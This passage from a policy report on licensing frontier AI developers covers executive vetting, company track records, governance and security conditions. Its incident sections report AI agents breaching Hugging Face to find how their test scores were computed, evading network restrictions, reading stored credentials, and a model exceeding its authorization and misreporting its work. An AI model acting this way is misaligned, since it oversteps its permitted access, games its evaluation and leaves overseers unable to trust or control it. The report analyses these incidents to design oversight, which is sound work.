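Despite the fivefold difference, predicting new misconduct from a past record would usually be wrong. About 0.6% of all advisers had a new misconduct disclosure in a given year, so the rate among past offenders was roughly 3%. A regulator that barred all past offenders would exclude about 97 people who would have had a clean year for every three who would not. That may be justified for a post where one bad decision could do great harm. But the study measured wrongs such as unsuitable sales and unauthorized trading, so it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI executive would release a dangerous model under commercial pressure.

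Britain is now reducing its vetting, and the government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden. Under the Treasury's plans, banks would fill some senior posts after checking the candidate themselves and notifying the regulator. Statute would no longer require annual certification or statements of responsibilities, though regulators could keep versions of them in their own rules. A minority of those the Treasury consulted warned that pressure from inside a firm, such as from its group headquarters, might lead it to appoint unsuitable people.

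The main complaint is about the volume of applications, which would hardly be a problem for frontier AI. The PRA approved 1,130 senior-manager applications in 2024–25 and the FCA approved 5,264. If the United States has five to ten frontier developers and each has ten posts to vet, the office would assess 50 to 100 people at the start and fewer each year after that.

### The posts at a frontier developer

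No examination or professional license shows that someone can run a frontier laboratory. The office would have to define competence separately for each post.

| Post | What competence would mean | What the office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Understands the main risks well enough to delay a profitable release | Past decisions to stop or postpone a project; other jobs |
| Head of research | Can recognize unexpected capabilities during training and knows when to halt a run | Experience with large training runs; former colleagues' accounts of how problems were handled |
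| Head of safety | Can design tests for dangerous capabilities and explain what the tests would miss | Earlier evaluations, reviewed by outside specialists |
| Head of security | Can protect weights from foreign intelligence services and from employees | Response to past intrusions; performance in a simulated theft |
| Board chair | Can follow a technical dispute and is willing to dismiss the chief executive | Financial and personal ties to founders and suppliers |
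| Controlling founders | As owners, honesty and sound finances; technical skill only if they also manage | Source of funds, loans secured on shares, other businesses, voting agreements |

Interviews would matter more than they do in banking because paper qualifications reveal less. The office could give a candidate for chief executive a file on an imaginary model that is due for release in three days. In the file, two of fifty test runs have produced a working cyberattack, and the head of safety wants another two weeks. The candidate would explain what else they needed to know and what would justify releasing the model on time. Candidates would rehearse for such interviews, so the office should compare their answers with their conduct in earlier jobs.

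### Credentials, politics and founders

Critics of vetting say that it favors people with conventional careers. The PRA heard a similar worry, that banks might propose candidates who resembled their existing executives to make approval easier. The problem could be worse in AI, because if "experience" meant having trained a frontier model, almost everyone who qualified would come from the same few companies. The office can reduce this bias by testing whether candidates can do the tasks in a post and by accepting related experience. A person who has protected a nuclear laboratory's secrets may be a better head of security than someone with ten years at an AI company. The Flowers case is a warning against taking this too far, since the people around a weak chair may not make up for the weakness.

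Political screening is a more serious danger. "Character" is vague enough that officials could use it against an executive who has criticized the president. The government showed in June, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, that it can already act against a single developer's products, and a fit-and-proper test would let it act against a named person as well.

Bank chartering offers some reassurance. The OCC must give written reasons for a denial and now plans to publish every one. In *Skinny Charters*, Zaring (2025) used plagiarism software to compare federal chartering decisions and found them similar, which he takes as some evidence that the OCC follows precedent. But similar wording does not prove equal treatment. The Wise and bunq letters share long passages of legal text, and an official could use the same passages to introduce a biased finding.

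Other evidence suggests that regulators' attitudes matter a great deal. The OCC (2026) reports that it received fewer than four charter applications a year on average from 2011 to 2014, but recently received 40 in 18 months. Comptroller Jonathan Gould blames earlier regulators for signaling that newcomers should not apply. Economic conditions also changed, but if he is even partly right, officials can discourage applicants without refusing any of them. Competitors may also press for refusals, as the ICBA, a trade group for community banks, did when it urged the OCC to reject Wise's application.

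An AI statute could limit these risks by listing the facts that count against a person, ruling out political speech as grounds for refusal, and setting a deadline for decisions. Refused candidates should be able to appeal to a court. The OCC's letters refer applicants to its own ombudsman, which would be too weak a protection against a politically motivated refusal.

Special voting rights can let founders keep control of a firm. Anthropic's founders, for example, hold a narrow majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote them if they stay united. A license can still treat management and ownership separately, so the office could bar a founder from serving as chief executive while letting him or her keep the shares and their income.

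If a founder is unfit even to vote their shares, the law needs a way to give those votes to someone else. EU bank supervisors can seek to suspend the voting rights of an owner whose influence endangers a bank. The US Defense Department sometimes requires the foreign owners of a military contractor to hand most of their voting power to approved American citizens. An AI license could require founders to agree in advance that an independent trustee would vote their shares if the office found them unfit and a court upheld the finding.

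A trustee could replace the founder, but employees might not accept the replacement. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days even though he had no controlling block of shares. The office should therefore ask every developer, when it first applies, who would take over if the founder had to leave, and vet that person as well.

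## Refusing a license because of the firm's record

A licensing office may approve every executive at a frontier developer and still doubt the company, because bad practices can continue after the people who started them have left. The office therefore has to decide which parts of the company's past should count.

Breaches of law are the easiest part of a firm's record to establish. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier federal order on users' privacy. The case is weak evidence about whether Meta can contain a dangerous model, but better evidence about how it treats a regulator's orders. The record should also include safety incidents in which nobody broke the law. Late or misleading reports should count heavily against a firm, since the office will depend on what the firm tells it.

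Punishing employees who raise concerns should also count against a firm. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, under terms that put their vested shares at risk. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Broken public commitments are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report, and 60 British legislators later accused it of breaking an international pledge. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. The office should distinguish between breaking a promise and openly withdrawing it, because companies would promise less if it penalized every withdrawal. Anthropic's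 change is still a reason to write a pause rule into the license, where the company could not revise it alone.

### How prosecutors and a casino regulator weigh the past

US prosecutors make a similar judgment when they decide whether to charge a company. The Justice Department tells them to consider how serious and widespread the misconduct was, whether the company has done it before, whether it came forward promptly, what it has fixed, and whom a conviction would hurt. Since 2022 they have also generally given less weight to criminal cases resolved more than ten years before the new misconduct, and to civil cases resolved more than five years before it. They ask whether the same managers were in charge both times. The five- and ten-year periods are probably too long for AI, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT five years ago.

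In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already made an earlier deal with it. The figure is a good reason to check whether promised repairs happened. But a licensing office can't use it to estimate how likely a particular developer is to have another incident, because it measures the share of cases with a repeat offender rather than the chance that an offender will repeat, and because large companies have more employees who might break the law.

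The Massachusetts Gaming Commission had to weigh what Wynn Resorts had concealed against the changes the company had since made. Wynn Resorts was building a $2.6 billion casino near Boston when *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that employees accused its founder, Steve Wynn, of sexual misconduct. Investigators found that some executives had known of allegations and kept them quiet. The company had not told the commission about a $7.5 million settlement when it applied for its license. By the time the commission ruled in April 2019, Wynn had resigned and sold his shares, several of the executives had left, and the board had new members. The commission let the company keep its license, fined it $35 million and required an independent monitor.

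A change of management thus saved a company that had misled its licensing authority. The casino was also two months from opening, and refusal would have put thousands of jobs at risk, so it is hard to know how much the new managers mattered.

### The incidents of 2026

Most of the serious incidents involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly looking for information about how the test calculated their scores.

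OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused more work on its most capable models. It also disclosed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during wrongly configured security tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. In another case, Australia learned in September that an AI agent had entered a Medicare portal in June. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same month that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A licensing office could count the delay in Meta's favor if it could confirm the reason.

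The developers that look worst on this list are those that published the most. A developer with no reported incidents may have run safer tests, run fewer tests, or not checked its logs.

### Where assessors would disagree

| Factor | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the three organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | About 700 agents attacked a company that many developers rely on | Models breached three organizations, and a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
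| Recency | July 2026 | April 2026 onward |
| Repetition | Another agent evaded its restrictions in September | Three breaches, then a fourth incident disclosed in September |
| Candor | The victim disclosed first; OpenAI published a full report in August | Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, more than two months after the earliest breach |
| Repair | Paused some training for two weeks, and more after September | Stopped outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks |
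| Management | Same chief executive | Same chief executive |

One assessor might treat OpenAI's September incident as proof that the summer's repairs had failed. Another might point out that it involved a single agent and that OpenAI stopped the run, which could mean its monitoring had improved. They disagree about whether the two incidents had the same cause, which the office could investigate.

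How candid Anthropic was depends largely on when it discovered the breaches. If it knew in the spring, it kept quiet for months, but if it found them in July while reviewing old tests, it did what an office should want. The same question arises in the Medicare case. A license should therefore require developers to record when they first suspected an incident, so the office can tell slow detection from slow reporting.

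On these facts, either record would justify withholding a license until the company shows outside testers that it can contain its agents, but not refusing one outright.

### Why disclosure can cost too much

A developer that expects the office to hold incidents against it has a reason to hide them. Suppose a company finds that its agent entered someone else's network and thinks there is a 20% chance the office will learn of it without being told. If reporting the incident would delay its license and cost it $5 billion, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the penalty for hiding it exceeds $25 billion. Protecting whistleblowers helps by making discovery more likely. If the chance were 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed $10 billion.

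A fine of that kind doesn't help if a company can lose its license just for disclosing an incident. A company that expects to lose its license for telling the truth risks little more by lying, apart from the prosecution of its executives, because the office can take the license away only once. A promptly reported incident should therefore lead to refusal only if it reveals something worse, such as deliberate lawbreaking or a danger the company cannot fix.

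Under the Justice Department's 2025 Criminal Division policy, a company can avoid prosecution if it reports its own misconduct before the government is about to find out, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, and if there are no aggravating facts. If a whistleblower complains both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days. An AI office would need a much shorter deadline, probably of days, because an agent may still be loose in someone's systems. The developer could report what it knew at first and correct the report later without penalty.

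Aviation goes further and protects reports of near misses. Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to describe mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later finds a violation, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported within ten days, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and caused no accident. Anonymity would work badly for frontier AI because there are so few developers that almost any useful description would identify the company. The law would instead have to forbid the office from refusing a license because of a near-miss report. This rule would protect a report that an agent had tried and failed to leave its test network, but not a report that an agent had broken into another company.

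Airlines have a separate program, under which the FAA waives fines for violations that they disclose and correct. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that 46 of its aircraft had missed required inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for more than a week. After whistleblowers took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A developer should likewise lose its credit for reporting an incident if it keeps running the system that caused it before fixing the fault.

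### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An office with this much discretion could also use a company's record as a pretext for refusing a license. The June suspension of two Anthropic models gives some idea of how a dispute over a developer's conduct can go when there is no procedure for handling it.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. Two days later Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury secretary that users could bypass the safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to the models without a license. The order covered foreigners inside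 the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone.

The government argued that the danger was urgent and the company uncooperative. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). If this account is accurate, few regulators would have waited weeks for a hearing.

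Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also says the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

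The reasons for the order were open to dispute. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter named the risk of military use. Bloomberg also saw the letter, but reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence (The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are designed for goods, software and information that cross borders, but a frontier model usually stays in the United States while customers use it remotely.

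Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including future models. These promises resemble license conditions, but Anthropic had to negotiate them while its best models were offline.

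*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) criticizes the administration for deciding in near-total secrecy when companies may release models and who gets them first. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center warns that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model and release one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

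An AI office would also have to decide whether to count the episode against Anthropic. Officials blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But Anthropic had no legal duty to grant an informal request, and it obeyed the formal order the same evening. The office could fairly examine whether the company had misjudged the risk. It should not treat the disagreement itself as misconduct, because that would teach developers to agree with officials even when the officials are wrong.

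### Reasons, hearings and free speech

The Constitution may limit how an office refuses a license. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers write to train models, though not the models' weights. Where it applies, a licensing scheme generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal. Mark and Scher were considering the approval of individual models. Refusing a license to a whole company would also stop work that nobody considers dangerous, so judges might demand a stronger justification.

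These protections matter because officials can disguise retaliation as a judgment about reliability. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public statements. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), an internal Pentagon memo cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level. The judge also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if asked.

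On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of a parallel designation under another rule. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). The majority also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Both cases concern military purchasing, a smaller matter than a license to operate at all, but they suggest that a company cannot count on the courts to agree when it alleges retaliation.

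Companies should have the same protections against politically motivated refusals as individual candidates. The statute should also set how long each event counts against a company, and forbid the office to penalize a company for refusing to sell to the government. Before deciding, the office should send the company its evidence and proposed reasons, and let it answer at a hearing. Secret evidence could go to a judge and to lawyers with security clearances.

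Emergencies need a faster procedure. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would let senior officials order a developer to stop dangerous activities immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government could still have acted against Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, but would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June.

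### Companies that already have customers

The first applicants for an AI license would include companies with hundreds of millions of users. Refusing one of them would cut off businesses and public services that use its products and had done nothing wrong. A licensing office that can only grant or refuse a license might therefore approve almost any large company, while turning away a newcomer with a better record.

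Under US administrative law, a licensee that applies on time to renew a license for continuing work can generally keep using the old one until the agency decides. A developer applying for the first time under a new law would have no old license, so Congress would need to give existing companies a temporary permit, with an end date, while the office examined their records.

The Australian state of Victoria let an unfit company keep operating without declaring it fit. In 2021 an official inquiry concluded that Crown Melbourne was unsuitable to run its casino, but warned that closing the casino immediately would harm employees and others who were not to blame. The state let it operate for two years under a special manager with power to direct the company. Crown would then lose its license automatically unless the regulator was satisfied that it had become suitable. In 2024 the regulator decided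 that Crown was suitable.

An AI office could do the same. It could also let a developer with a bad record keep serving its existing models, if they were safe enough, but forbid new frontier training until the company proved that it could contain its agents.

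## Governance and security conditions in the license

A developer with honest managers and a clean record can still release a model too early or lose it to thieves. Bank regulators try to prevent similar mistakes by telling banks how to organize risky decisions, and an AI license could do the same. The license's governance conditions would set out who must agree before the developer trains, uses or releases a model, and its security conditions how well the developer must protect the model and the research behind it.

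### A contested release under a license

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization or for how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The company announced the delay the day before its annual developers' conference.

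OpenAI made this choice without a license. Suppose Lab L, the developer from the earlier example, has a similar model and its chief executive insists on launching it at a conference in six weeks.

Under a license, L would have begun a written record before it trained the model. In it, the managers would have stated what they expected the model to be able to do, how they would contain it, and which test results would make them stop. They might have written that the model must not exceed its authorization in more than one long task in 1,000. Managers can agree on a limit like this more easily before they have a launch date to meet.

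L's engineers next want to use the model for their own work, weeks before customers get it. The license would require the chief safety officer to approve this internal deployment in writing. A rule that covers only releases is too narrow, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack were still in internal tests. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests three days later, four days before the attack began. A rule on internal use would have required a named officer to approve the restart and explain why it was safe.

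A tester at L then finds that the model used a password without permission in three out of 1,000 long tasks. Her manager thinks this is too rare to delay the launch. A protected reporting channel would let her take the result directly to the safety officer or the board, and the license would forbid L from punishing her for it.

The safety officer's staff repeat the test. They work in a separate risk function, so the head of product cannot set their pay or edit their results. They find four cases in 1,000. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, that rate would produce 4,000 cases. The safety officer refuses to approve the release.

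At many companies, the chief executive could now replace the safety officer with a more agreeable one. The license would let only the board dismiss this officer, and would require L to explain any dismissal to the licensing office. The chief executive can still appeal to the board's risk committee, most of whose members have no job at L and no important business with it. The committee reads both sides' arguments, questions the tester, and hires an outside specialist to check the results. It could delay the launch, approve it, or let a few customers use the model with its access to passwords turned off. It has to record the reasons for its decision.

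If the head of product would lose a $2 million bonus because the launch slipped into the next quarter, she has a strong reason to dismiss four cases in 1,000. The license could forbid bonuses that depend on a launch date and require L to hold back part of executives' pay for several years in case a release goes badly. But executives who own shares may still profit from an early launch, especially just before a company goes public.

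If the committee approves a limited release, L's internal auditors would later check that password access was off and that the risk staff had run the tests they reported. The auditors should report to a different board committee, because they also check the safety officer's work.

The committee could still make the wrong decision. But it would have seen the tester's numbers before the launch, and the chief executive could not have hidden the dispute from the committee by replacing the safety officer.

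### Governance at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI already has a committee with some of these powers. When it restructured in October 2025, it accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

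The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, though he may attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company. No other developer has to follow these terms.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested delays to two releases and that nobody had resisted. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models. The public does not know which models he meant, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack.

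Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. By September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement with Delaware requires that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named the second of these directors. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was an OpenAI customer.

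The coalition also found no public sign that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company. A lack of staff may matter more than who sits on which board. Part-time directors can hardly question a complicated safety test if everyone who understands it works for the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, testified that the directors had lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed," Courthouse News reports. A license should therefore give the committee a budget, its own technical staff, and the right to speak to any employee privately.

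Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less directly involved in decisions about individual models. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can replace most of the directors but do not approve releases. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the trust. If those two had wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could have replaced directors, but probably not before the launch.

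### State law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's published plan to cover its internal governance, the security of its unreleased weights, and catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The developer must also give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report them, and send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. The law lets the developer decide who can stop a release.

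The developer also decides how much its plan promises. OpenAI published a new plan in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain says this plan is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which covers models in internal use and calls for stopping further development if a model reaches a critical level of capability. The new plan mostly covers models that outsiders can use, and it leaves out the commitment to stop. If OpenAI broke that commitment, California might be unable to enforce it because it is not in the new plan. A governance condition in a license would apply whether or not the developer had included it in its plan.

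The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would also make large developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally or release it. The yearly compliance audit would assess whether the senior staff responsible for the plan had enough authority to carry it out. But these clauses let the developer choose how much authority to give those staff, so a safety officer who could only advise might be enough.

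The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to the bank model. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build controls on their models, create an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which the committee would receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator and ensure that the company fixed any problems. That wording gives the committee no express power to stop a launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor might be much more demanding than another's.

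On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). A license could make these promises compulsory and add the power to stop a launch, which they lack.

### Do risk committees and risk officers make banks safer?

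After the financial crisis, Congress required large, publicly traded bank holding companies to have a risk committee on the board. Since 2014 the Federal Reserve has required an independent director to chair it and at least one member to have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The largest groups must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

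In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk functions, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days.

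The banks chose these arrangements themselves, so caution may explain both the powerful risk officers and the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years and still found that a higher score went with lower risk. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks, but not for changes within a bank, such as a new chief executive who strengthens the risk function and cuts risky lending in the same year.

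Who the chief risk officer reports to also seems to matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks performed better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Having more independent directors did not predict better performance. Banks chose their reporting lines too, so this result has the same weakness.

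The evidence is less encouraging where the law forced banks to change. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen compared banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer after 2010 with banks that already had them, and found no clear evidence that the requirement reduced risk. Supervisors were changing many other rules at the time, and a study of relatively few banks could miss a modest benefit. Still, these mandated changes are closer to what an AI license would require, and the result suggests that a bank may gain little from a risk officer it appoints only because the law requires one.

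Wells Fargo had a risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal auditors while its employees were opening as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The head of the retail bank set the sales targets that drove the fraud, and the retail bank's risk officer reported to her. In May 2015 managers told directors that the bank had fired 230 employees over its sales practices. The directors learned from a settlement in September 2016 that the number was about 5,300. In January 2025 the OCC fined the former retail risk officer $10 million and the former chief auditor $7 million.

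An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. A chief safety officer who reports to the board will learn little if the safety staff in each research team still depend on the head of research for promotion. The license should give the officer authority over those staff, and the committee should see test results before managers summarize them.

### Protecting weights and research secrets

Good decisions about release matter less if someone steals the model. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should probably withstand.

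| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten specialists, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
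| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. In the longer run, RAND suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it over a connection limited to ten megabits a second would take more than nine days, which gives the developer time to notice.

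That defense is useless for research secrets, because an idea for training models more cheaply might fit in an email. Insiders are also hard to stop because they need access to do their jobs. US prosecutors accused a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of pasting confidential information about the company's AI computing systems into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. They also said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A license could require background checks, limits on what each employee can read, and a second person's approval before anyone copies sensitive files.

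Close monitoring of employees can also expose those who report safety problems. If the security team reads everyone's messages, it can identify who used an anonymous reporting channel on the company network. The channel should therefore run on a system the company cannot search.

AI agents are a newer kind of insider. According to Not For Private Gain, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems during the July incident and read hundreds of stored credentials. RAND designed its levels around human attackers, but a developer that gives an agent an account on its network should protect the weights from that agent too.

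Developers' public statements do not show clearly which security level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened its security against criminal groups and most other attackers, excluding sophisticated insiders and states that specifically targeted the company. That puts it below level 4, and the exclusion of some insiders makes it hard to say that it fully meets level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends roughly level 2 for models with dangerous biological or hacking capabilities, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These are targets, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how secure the company is.

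In August 2026, OpenAI described encryption, restricted network access and extra monitoring for its Astra model. *Not For Private Gain* notes, however, that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not set out in advance which protections a model with critical capabilities would need.

A license could require level 3 for every frontier model and level 4 for those that could greatly help an attacker or speed up AI research. It should not yet require level 5, which would amount to a ban. RAND judged that no developer could reach that level at the time, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The office should make developers test their security by hiring skilled attackers with the time and budget that match the required level. Failing such a test would be a good reason to delay training, though passing it does not prove that a system is secure.

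### Prescribing structures or results

The license could require specific committees and officers, or it could require the developer to keep its risks low and let it choose how. An examiner can quickly check whether a committee exists, but the Wells Fargo case shows that this may reveal little about how well the company manages risk. A duty to keep risks low is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. But it protects poorly against rare disasters, because a developer can take the same bad risk for years before anything goes wrong.

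In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mainly with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers follow them, and adding more specific rules over time. They reason that safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They add that the law might need more rules from the start if these assumptions are wrong.

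Their argument is strong for technical methods. Safety tests written into law in 2024 might have missed hundreds of agents coordinating on a hidden message board. RAND's security levels suit this approach because they specify the attacker to defend against and let the developer choose the defenses.

The case for broadly worded duties is weaker on the question of who can stop a release, because that question changes much more slowly than the technology. A vague duty would let the chief executive decide that an advisory committee was enough, and it would also make political retaliation easier.

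The license should therefore specify who can dismiss the safety officer, who must approve each stage, what the committee can see, and how employees can reach it. It should be flexible about which body holds these powers. Alphabet's board oversees advertising and many other businesses, so a separate committee for Google DeepMind might pay closer attention to its models. The office could accept that arrangement if the committee could see the test results and overrule the head of the laboratory.

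## Assessing safety culture

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. Because of it, two developers with identical committees can react differently to a strange test result two days before a launch: one delays the launch to find the cause, while the other notes the result and releases the model. Nobody can measure these habits directly, so regulators in the nuclear industry try to infer them from surveys, interviews and records. US nuclear regulators began to take the problem seriously after a near-accident in Ohio.

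### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found, by chance, a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

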